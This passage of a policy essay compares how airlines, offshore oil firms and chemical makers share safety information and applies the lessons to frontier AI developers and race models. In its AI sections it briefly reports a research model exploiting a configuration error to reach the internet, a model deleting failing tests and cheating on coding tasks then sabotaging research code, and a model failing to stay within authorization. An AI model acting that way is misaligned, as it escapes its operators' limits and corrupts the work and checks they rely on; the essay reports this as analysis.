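The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run the system since 1976. A pilot who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA removes the names of people and companies, adds the report to a public database and returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of reporting. If the pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents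 or crimes.

Individual pilots decide whether to report to ASRS. An airline worried about its reputation could not keep a near miss secret if its crew reported it, and a competitor could read the report without dealing with the airline.

### From the cockpit to other airlines

From the 1990s the airlines added programmes that depend on the companies' own cooperation. Suppose a pilot approaching an airport in Northern California hears an alarm warning of high ground, although the aircraft is where it should be. Information about the alarm can reach other airlines in five steps:

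1. The pilot reports it to the airline through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews the report and decides what needs fixing. The pilot faces no legal or disciplinary action unless the conduct was deliberate or criminal.
2. A recorder on the aircraft has logged its height, speed and alarms. The airline copies these data for its Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme. Federal rules stop the FAA from using them to punish anyone, with the same exceptions.
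3. The airline removes whatever identifies the crew or the company and sends the report and the data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds them under a written agreement with each airline.
4. MITRE removes details that could still identify the flight, such as the aircraft's tail number, and combines the data with radar tracks and with other airlines' flights.
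5. A board on which the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions sit decides whether to authorise a study. If the study finds a danger, the board refers it to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), another joint body, which decides whether airlines or the government should act.

After airlines reported a growing number of false or overcautious terrain alarms in Northern California, MITRE studied the alarms. Analysts later used the findings to locate other places in the country with the same problem. CAST then adopted three safety measures, according to ASIAS's *About* page.

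Pooling helps because the events that precede accidents are rare. Suppose a dangerous combination of errors occurs once in 200,000 flights. An airline that operates 100,000 flights a year will see it about once every two years and may blame one careless crew. In a pool of nine million flights, it will appear about 45 times, often enough to show a pattern. The value of the lessons a firm receives (R in the sharing condition) is therefore large, especially for small airlines, and no airline can get it by studying its own data more closely.

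The FAA (2020) told Congress that ASIAS began with only a few airlines, and that participants were unwilling to hand over sensitive data until it had rules for protecting the data and concealing who supplied it. The FAA also promised not to use the data to punish participants. Since 2012, a federal law has exempted such voluntary safety data from public-records requests.

Airlines also exchange some information less anonymously. At closed meetings called InfoShare, usually held twice a year, their safety staff describe recent events, including near misses, to colleagues from other companies that may compete for the same passengers.

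### How much the airlines share

Participation grew fast after 2007. The first two columns of figures below come from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), and the last column comes from the FAA.

| | 2007 | January 2013 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating airlines | 11 | 44 | 45 |
| Flights with recorder data | A few hundred thousand | More than 9 million | More than 31 million |
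| Safety reports | Not given | More than 136,000 | 500,000 |

The 2020 figure also includes reports from air traffic controllers and others, so the rise in airlines' own reports was smaller than it looks. By 2020, every major American airline and 98 operators of business aircraft were taking part.

In 2013 the participating airlines flew 95 per cent of the country's large-airline operations, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41 per cent. Twenty-four of the 44 airlines supplied such data, and ASIAS had none from some aircraft types that made more than 100,000 flights a year. According to the auditors, this was because some airlines had no FOQA programme, older aircraft lacked the equipment, and one carrier captured only 60 to 75 per cent of its data because it had too few maintenance staff to download them. The auditors did not list a wish to keep information from competitors, though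 an airline with that motive could easily have given one of these other reasons.

Voluntary reports are also biased, because people choose what to report and seldom report the most dangerous events. MITRE therefore treats ASAP reports as signs of possible risk and checks them against other data. Recorder data are harder to distort, because the recorder logs a bad landing whether or not the pilot mentions it. An airline can still withhold the data, but free riding by sending only trivial reports is harder than it would be if airlines exchanged only written accounts.

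Disputes about punishment have done more visible damage to safety reporting at airlines than competition has. American Airlines' Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) for pilots, a voluntary reporting scheme, lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on its protections against discipline. Lawsuits are another threat to reporting, and a monopoly could face either problem. Also in 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat ASAP reports as privileged when families sued over the crash of a Comair jet.

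Confidentiality makes airlines willing to tell one another about dangers, but it also keeps this information from some of the people best placed to check whether the airlines have dealt with them. The FAA's own inspectors may not use the airlines' confidential data to oversee them. When the auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts in 2013, 74 per cent of those familiar with ASIAS thought that seeing even national trends would improve their work. The FAA had planned to give its staff access to trends in 2010 but postponed this to December 2015. The news site HSToday reported that inspectors still lacked national trend information when the auditors returned to the subject in 2021.

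### What the safety record can and cannot show

MITRE and the Flight Safety Foundation both report that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS can have contributed very little to this, because it began only in 2007. MITRE credits CAST, which in those years worked mainly from investigations of past accidents. Airlines did not have to reveal anything confidential for CAST to learn from a crash that federal investigators had already explained in public.

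The later record is better evidence for ASIAS, though still weak. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in February 2009, the larger US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without an accident that killed more than one person. But in the same period the FAA also tightened its rules on pilplots' training and rest, and airlines replaced old aircraft. The most direct sign that shared data led to action is the safety measures based on it. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on shared data, rather than in response to an accident or serious incident. *What ASIAS Has Wrought*, an undated Aviation Week article, counts 19 measures from ASIAS data. The number of accidents they prevented is unknown.

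The run ended on January 29, 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, and had been much closer in 85 of those cases. The FAA had access to these data, but the helicopter route stayed open.

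The NRC's 2001 study of deregulated industries, by Vicki Bier and colleagues, found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Long-term safety improved in both aviation and rail after deregulation, and competitive pressure sometimes led companies to spend more on maintenance. Bier and colleagues saw more danger in the transition than in deregulation itself, because mergers and rapid staff cuts disrupted people's jobs and responsibilities.

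Competition may not have caused the improvement, since flying had been getting safer long before fares were deregulated in 1978. *Changing Business as Usual* reports 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. On those figures, the accident rate per flight fell roughly thirtyfold or more. Deregulation evidently did not stop this trend, and airlines remained willing to share safety information afterward.

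Airlines may share safety information partly because it gives rivals little they could use to take passengers. Airlines buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, as utilities bought their reactors, and they compete on fares, routes and schedules, which a pilot's account of a bad landing approach does not reveal. This reason does not apply to the companies that design the aircraft.

### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

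Boeing and Airbus compete on design, price and delivery dates. Both take part in ASIAS, aviation's main exchange of safety data. Boeing was a member when it withheld information about flight-control software on its 737 MAX.

In 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, which was offering its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but decided to put new engines on its existing 737 because that was quicker. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly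 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put great pressure on Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule, and described a "culture of concealment" at the company. Boeing had told airlines that pilots qualified on the older 737 would not need simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the training turned out to be required. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and more training. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when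 MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the outcome catastrophic.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. The FAA's report on training therefore left out MCAS, and so did the airlines' manuals. (A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.) Some crews did not learn that the system existed until after the first crash. In a November 2018 ASRS report, an American captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient".

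Boeing had little reason to fear that Airbus would copy MCAS, which corrected a quirk of Boeing's own aircraft. Boeing hid the software from its regulator and customers because disclosure would have made the 737 MAX more expensive to adopt. In the sharing condition, Boeing's loss from disclosure was c, the profit lost when customers leave, while m, the profit lost to copying, was close to zero. The argument against using INPO as a model for AI focuses on secret methods, but the 737 MAX suggests that a company selling its own design may hide a hazard even when rivals have nothing to copy.

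Besides rivalry, the House committee blamed mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and the fact that Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Airbus faced just as much competition without producing an MCAS. But the case shows that membership of a sharing scheme is a poor guide to what a company will reveal when a particular piece of information threatens a sale.

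The aftermath also bears on whether an accident hurts the rival. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and 380 in 2019, when regulators grounded the MAX, while Airbus's deliveries rose from 800 to 863. Airbus could take only a limited number of Boeing's customers because its factories already had years of orders to fill. Even so, Airbus may well have gained overall, which would make its spillover loss, D, negative. D was probably positive for the airlines, which rely on passengers' confidence in flying.

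### The offshore commission's plan

The closest attempt by competing companies to copy INPO came after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, which killed eleven workers and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months.

Oil companies compete less for customers than airlines do. Crude sells at much the same price whoever produces it, so a company does not win buyers from its rivals by drilling more safely. But the companies bid against one another for federal drilling leases, and what each knows about the rock under the sea affects its bids. The contractors that do most of the work offshore compete more directly, because an oil company that hears of a contractor's poor safety record can hire a different one.

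The 2011 offshore commission listed companies' fear of exposing proprietary information among the obstacles to an institute like INPO. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, had dismissed that worry when he testified in November 2010. "Safety is not proprietary," he told the commission, and said that ExxonMobil shared its best practices within and beyond the oil industry. Tillerson was more cautious about copying INPO. He thought the industry could adopt INPO's principles for sharing practices and assessing competence, but pointed out that oil companies kept moving into new places with new technology.

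Transocean failed to share information about an important hazard even among its own crews, where it had no competitor to fear. In December 2009, gas and fluid surged up a well beneath one of its rigs in the North Sea while the crew was replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater. The crew closed the well in time. Four months later, Transocean's crew on the Deepwater Horizon was doing much the same thing when the well blew out. The offshore commission found that the lessons Transocean had drawn from the first event never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

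The commission wanted its proposed safety institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. API also wrote many of the technical standards that the government adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had slipped from best practice to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. API had also opposed both a rule requiring safety management systems and changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

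The commission suggested that the government, which owns the oil beneath federal waters, could require companies to join an institute as a condition of drilling. A similar condition had already led competitors to cooperate. After the blowout, the government required companies seeking permits to show that they could contain a runaway deepwater well, and ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a shared company with equipment for doing so. Other producers could join or pay for access.

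### The Center for Offshore Safety

API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011, against the commission's advice, and made membership voluntary. In the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), a committee of engineers and social scientists repeated the call for an independent body, suggesting that the Center separate from API and that every company working offshore be required to join. The committee counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf, and noted that their differing economic interests and views of safety kept them from belonging to any single association. It also found that people studying the industry commonly lacked complete and accurate data on accidents and near misses.

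The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that companies did not have to be members to benefit. The Center put its audit documents online for free, and almost every audit of the safety management systems that federal rules now require had used its methods. This is good evidence that competitors will give away at least general safeguard methods. Free access also removes a reason to join, since nonmembers get the tools without having to contribute data.

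Members do share some safety information. Since 2013 they have reported serious events to the Center, which publishes totals and analyses selected cases. In 2020 the members accounted for about two thirds of the hours worked in federal waters, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). The Center also collects data on how much critical maintenance, inspection and testing companies complete as planned. Operators averaged 89.2 per cent in 2021, and the lowest figure was 72.4 per cent. The Center publishes the range without naming the company that came last, which protects that company's reputation but removes most of the pressure on it to improve. At an INPO meeting, the other chief executives would know whose plant had come last.

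### SafeOCS

The federal government built a second exchange, SafeOCS, named after the outer continental shelf where the companies drill. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates drilling, pays for it, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it. Collia and Moreau (2019), in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*, describe how it developed. The regulator first proposed in 2013 that individual workers should report near misses, much as pilots do through ASRS. The companies preferred to check the details and send the reports themselves. This gave them control over what was disclosed, which airlines do not have over reports to ASRS.

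Offshore incident reports have stronger legal protection than aviation reports. Under a 2002 law on confidential statistics, courts cannot demand the reports or admit them as evidence, and regulators cannot use them for enforcement. Staff who wilfully disclose them face criminal penalties. Nine companies joined a pilot scheme and sent their existing incident records without having to reformat them. Government statisticians and independent specialists put the records into a common form and merged duplicates, since an oil company and its contractor might both report the same event. Representatives of the nine companies then met in secure rooms to study the combined data. Each representative could see their own company's records but only totals for the others.

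Twenty-two companies were participating by May 2022, 16 of them oil and gas producers. About 39 companies had producing leases in the Gulf at the end of 2021, so more than half of the producers were not participating. However, the 16 that were accounted for about 92 per cent of the Gulf's production in federal waters in 2020 and 87 per cent in 2021.

Staffing and expense seem likelier than fear of losing secrets to explain why shallow-water companies stayed out. That fear should have most deterred the large deepwater companies, which have the most valuable methods, but the production figures imply that most of them joined. Shallow-water companies are often smaller, with older equipment and less money. In the first three rounds of government-required audits, they averaged 11 deficiencies each, compared with 5 for deepwater operators.

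Contractors perform more than 80 per cent of offshore work, but only six of the 22 participants were not producers. A drilling contractor that admits to a near miss may lose its next contract to a competitor, so competition could well explain why so few took part. However, the regulator's rules on safety management apply directly only to producers, so contractors are also under less government pressure. No published evidence distinguishes between these two explanations.

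Mandatory reporting has not solved the problem either. Producers must report any failure of the valves that shut off a well in an emergency. Government statisticians compared these reports with other records and estimated that companies left almost 35 per cent of the failures unreported in 2019 and more than 41 per cent in 2020. Competition probably does not explain the gap, because a worn valve seat is not a trade secret and the law keeps reports to SafeOCS confidential. Most of the reported failures were on low-producing wells in shallow water, which again suggests that many of the unreported ones occurred at operators with few staff or weak procedures.

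The results so far are modest. In the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), the committee judged the offshore industry's data too immature to estimate the overall risk of a disaster. It noted improvements since 2010, including better reporting, but found that companies with strong safety cultures were not systematically helping those with less experience. INPO's visiting engineers provide this kind of help in the nuclear industry. The committee attributed the lack of such help offshore to the absence of an industry-wide effort, and thought that the regulator had lost its focus on safety culture after 2016.

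Comparison with Europe also suggests that competition was not the main problem. Between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, per hour worked, although many of the same companies competed in both. The offshore commission attributed the difference to safety cultures and regulation. The figures cover deaths rather than information sharing, but they make it hard to blame competition for all the safety problems in the Gulf.

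Offshore oil is therefore an imperfect test of the INPO model, because the industry never built the independent institute with inspections that the commission proposed. The Center belonged to a lobby group, companies did not have to join, and no insurer had the role that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited has for INPO. The Center's limited success could be due to any of these differences, to the large number of companies or, for contractors at least, to competition.

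### Responsible Care

The main American trade association for chemical companies required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care but did not check what they did. Canadian producers had launched the programme in 1985, after the Bhopal gas leak, and the American association made it a condition of membership a few years later. Members promised to follow shared codes on safety and pollution. *Changing Business as Usual* treats the programme as a partial success that worked more through pressure from other executives than through the threat of expulsion. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested it in their 2000 article *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using records of toxic emissions from American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies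 that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the programme's good name. The study shows that a shared reputation and peer pressure, which Rees considered central to INPO, can fail without inspections and penalties. It does not show that members withheld safety information from each other, because King and Lenox measured pollution and not the exchange of information.

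### What competitors shared

The airlines and oil companies shared some kinds of safety information much more readily than others.

| Kind of information | Airlines | Offshore oil companies |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Nearly all large airlines, with identities removed | Producers of most of the oil, but few contractors |
| Hazard warnings | Through ASRS, ASIAS and closed meetings | Through published analyses without company names |
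| Safeguard methods | Training and procedures that CAST recommends | Free audit tools and shared equipment for containing a blowout |
| Production methods | Outside the exchange | Outside the exchange |
| Performance ratings | Each airline sees its own results against an average | Published averages and ranges |

The chemical companies shared codes of practice, which are safeguard methods, but King and Lenox's data do not show what else the companies told one another. Boeing failed to give its customers and its regulator a hazard warning they needed about its own product.

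INPO gives its member companies one another's ratings and sends engineers from one company to inspect another's operations, which forces weak performers to explain themselves to their peers. ASIAS and SafeOCS do neither. Airlines have managed without these practices under a regulator that inspects every carrier and can ground it, so their record is better evidence that competitors will share lessons than that they will police one another.

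## What AI developers keep secret, and what speed is worth to them

Frontier AI developers resemble Boeing more than the airlines, since they design what they sell. According to the argument against INPO as a model for AI, they also compete on secret methods and on speed. These are separate problems, because a secret loses its value once rivals work it out for themselves, but a developer with nothing to hide may still put off dealing with a danger if it is in a hurry.

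### The market in late 2026

Only a few companies compete at the frontier. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts roughly four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses a looser definition and counts five to ten in the United States. The ranking also shifts. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, updated its index in September, Anthropic and OpenAI led it and Meta came third.

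Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

A company's lead can last longer than a model's, because the model that takes the lead often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Leads would look longer if it counted companies and ignored tiny differences, but they would still be short compared with the decades a electric utility could keep its territory.

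The leading AI developers have only a short lead. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. They found that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months.

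The money at stake has grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by then. The third-quarter figures below come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The annualised revenue figures below come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) and Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that relays a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI.

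| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (November filing) |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

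Customers can change suppliers within weeks. The Journal compared spending on OpenAI and Anthropic using data from OpenRouter, which sells businesses access to many developers' models. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s by early December. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so these swings probably exaggerate switching in the whole market. Even so, they support the claim that a developer could lose a lot of business if customers learned of a serious weakness in its model.

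### Whether AI could become a monopoly

If one company came to dominate AI, a government might let it keep the market and regulate its prices, as state commissions did for the old electric utilities. The company would have no rivals to hide its weaknesses from. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, include price regulation among the tools governments could borrow from utility law. They argue that a small oligopoly already controls the technologies that AI applications depend on. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly.

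A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of supplying a quantity, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

One argument for monopoly is that a single developer pays for training only once. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 million for every billion questions it answers. One developer answering 100 billion questions spends $2 billion. Two developers that each train a model and answer half the questions spend a total of $3 billion. A second argument is that a developer with a popular model collects more user conversations to train on, which improves the model and attracts still more users.

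Goldstein and Salib reject both arguments. They write that training costs are modest compared with the size of the market. By their rough figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run could bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. They also think that following the leader is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model sixteen months later would cost $250 million. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million, excluding research costs, to train a model better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

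Goldstein and Salib argue that data from conversations with users no longer matters much. Developers now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce resources are good problems and the virtual environments in which models attempt them. Users also have different tastes, so some will pay for two models even if one is better on average.

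The argument about training costs has become harder to accept as spending has grown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the Journal puts OpenAI's at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. Much of this money will go toward answering questions rather than training, but few newcomers could raise such sums. The argument about followers has held up better, since open models are still only months behind. Neither leader can yet charge what it likes. Bloomberg lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

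A developer loses less by revealing a method if its rivals would have reproduced it in four months anyway. But speed matters more when each advantage lasts only a few months, because the developer must keep finding new ones and a delay of a few weeks uses up a large part of each.

OpenAI's o1 shows how quickly competitors can match a secret method. Released in September 2024, it was the first prominent model to use reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that basically all the other frontier companies had replicated the approach.

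### What developers withhold

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data, computing power or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. The safety reason may be sincere, since instructions for building a powerful model would also help people who might misuse it. But both reasons would justify withholding the same details, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one matters.

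Some AI developers now keep even the computing power behind their models secret. Epoch AI's data include a figure for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A rival that knew the figure for a new model could estimate how much of its improvement came from extra spending and how much from a better method.

Developers also have legal reasons to hide their training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books it had collected. Publishing a list of sources could invite more such claims, and a monopoly would face the same risk.

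Raw reasoning traces are a more recent secret. A trace is the text a model produces while working through a problem, before it answers. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary and withheld the raw trace, citing users' experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the traces for signs of misbehaviour. The commercial risk is that a rival could train its own model on the traces, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from a Google model, and their model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics.

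Those traces are also some of the best evidence of why a model did something dangerous. A single trace in an incident report would be almost useless for training a rival's model, but a shared archive of many thousands might be worth stealing. An exchange of detailed incident reports could therefore become more commercially sensitive as it grew.

### Which safety lessons reveal a method

Incident reports are usually the easiest safety information to share without revealing production methods. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Another developer can check its own network for a similar error without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

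The separation is harder when training itself caused the incident. Suppose a model learns to delete failing tests because one of its training environments rewards it for having no failures. A full explanation would describe the environment, and Goldstein and Salib think environments are among the things developers now compete to build. But the useful lesson is often more general. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging research code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks largely prevented the unrelated bad behaviour. Other developers could use this technique without seeing Anthropic's programming tasks.

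Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for example. A developer can report the result without saying how it trained the model, but reporting it before release shows rivals how far its research has progressed. After release, the same result reveals much less because rivals can test the model themselves. Trout hopes that developers might warn one another by comparing test results before release, which is when those results are most sensitive.

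The testing procedure can be valuable too, because engineers improve products with many of the same techniques that testers use to learn the worst a model could do, such as giving it good tools and clever instructions. A developer could share the result and keep those techniques secret, but other developers would then find it harder to judge how thorough the test was.

Of all safety information, training methods overlap most with commercial secrets. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new models also invented facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. The same method produced all these improvements, so OpenAI could not have taught its rivals to make models more truthful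 this way without also teaching them to make models that customers liked better.

The overlap is still visible in late 2026. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Whatever OpenAI learned about correcting this dangerous fault would also help a rival sell its agents to businesses.

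Richard Ren and colleagues looked for the same overlap in safety tests in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with general ability, so a developer could improve them just by building a more capable model. Other results worsened with ability because more capable models knew more that would be useful for making weapons. A correlation across models does not prove that any particular safety technique would help a competitor, but it suggests that a developer can seldom tell from a safety score alone whether the technique behind it is commercially harmless.

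Developers lose the least by sharing safeguards that their customers would not pay for. A filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses, for example, does not attract customers, and it annoys a few by refusing legitimate questions. A rival that copied the filter would save the cost of developing its own but gain little else.

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model reaches its answers from the numbers inside it. A developer can publish a technique and its findings without releasing its model or training recipe, but understanding how models work can help people build better ones. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small mechanisms that recognise a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tasks based on this discovery to design H3, a new kind of language model meant to handle long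 texts with less computation. H3 did not replace the standard design, so Anthropic probably lost little by publishing. A developer would lose more by publishing a finding that made training much cheaper, and it cannot always predict which of its findings will have that effect.

### A race in which information is dangerous

Speed can be costly to safety even when developers have no methods to protect. The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each team has two numbers:

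- its ability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ
- its level of precaution, s, which it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety)

The team with the highest value of c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

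Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, e is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a precaution level above 0.3, the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of a safe success. If the leader chose 0.3, the other team could win only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain and gain it nothing. So the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, it would be 20 per cent. In general, the leader's precaution level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

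Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own ability, and when they know no team's ability, including their own. The table shows the results of their formulas for four cases.

| Teams | Enmity, e | Range of ability, μ | Disaster if no team knows any ability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
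| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

It is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak, because it would probably lose otherwise. When everyone knows everyone's ability, even a strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. More teams usually increase the danger, and less enmity between them reduces it. Knowing rivals' abilities is generally more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but it is safer when enmity is low and precautions affect the outcome more than ability does.

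The dangerous information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is how close each team is to winning, so the model is not an argument against every kind of INPO for AI. Rivals would learn little about each other's position from an account of a configuration error, but a good deal from the results of tests on an unreleased AI system. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they suggest sharing technologies as one way to reduce enmity. In any case, leading developers cannot stay ignorant of one another, because indexes such as Epoch AI's rank their released models within weeks and usually show a rival close behind.

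The model also assumes a single finish line, but in the real market the lead has changed many times without ending the competition. A later model, presented by The Anh Han and colleagues in their 2020 article *To Regulate or Not*, addresses this question of timing. In it, developers choose repeatedly between careful and careless work. Careless work is faster, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

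Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast and the race is short enough for the final prize to outweigh everything else. If the risk of a setback is above one third, developers as a group do better when all of them are careful. But careful developers tend to prevail on their own only if the risk is above about 78 per cent. Between those two values, competition pushes developers into haste that leaves them all worse off. Below one third, the group does better when everyone is hasty, at least if a setback harms nobody else. In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and Han and colleagues find cases where more risk-taking would be better for society. Whether a race rewards recklessness therefore depends on how soon somebody can win it and how often careless work fails.

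AI developers disagree with many economists about which kind of race they are in. Changes in the lead and the four-month lag of open models suggest a long contest with many small prizes, but Anthropic's stated plans suggest a short one. Mowshowitz, who read the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, says the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. If a developer did achieve it, each week's lead might produce a larger one, and no follower could catch up in four months. A lead of a few weeks would then be worth far more than the sales made in that time.

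### Safety rules that depend on rivals

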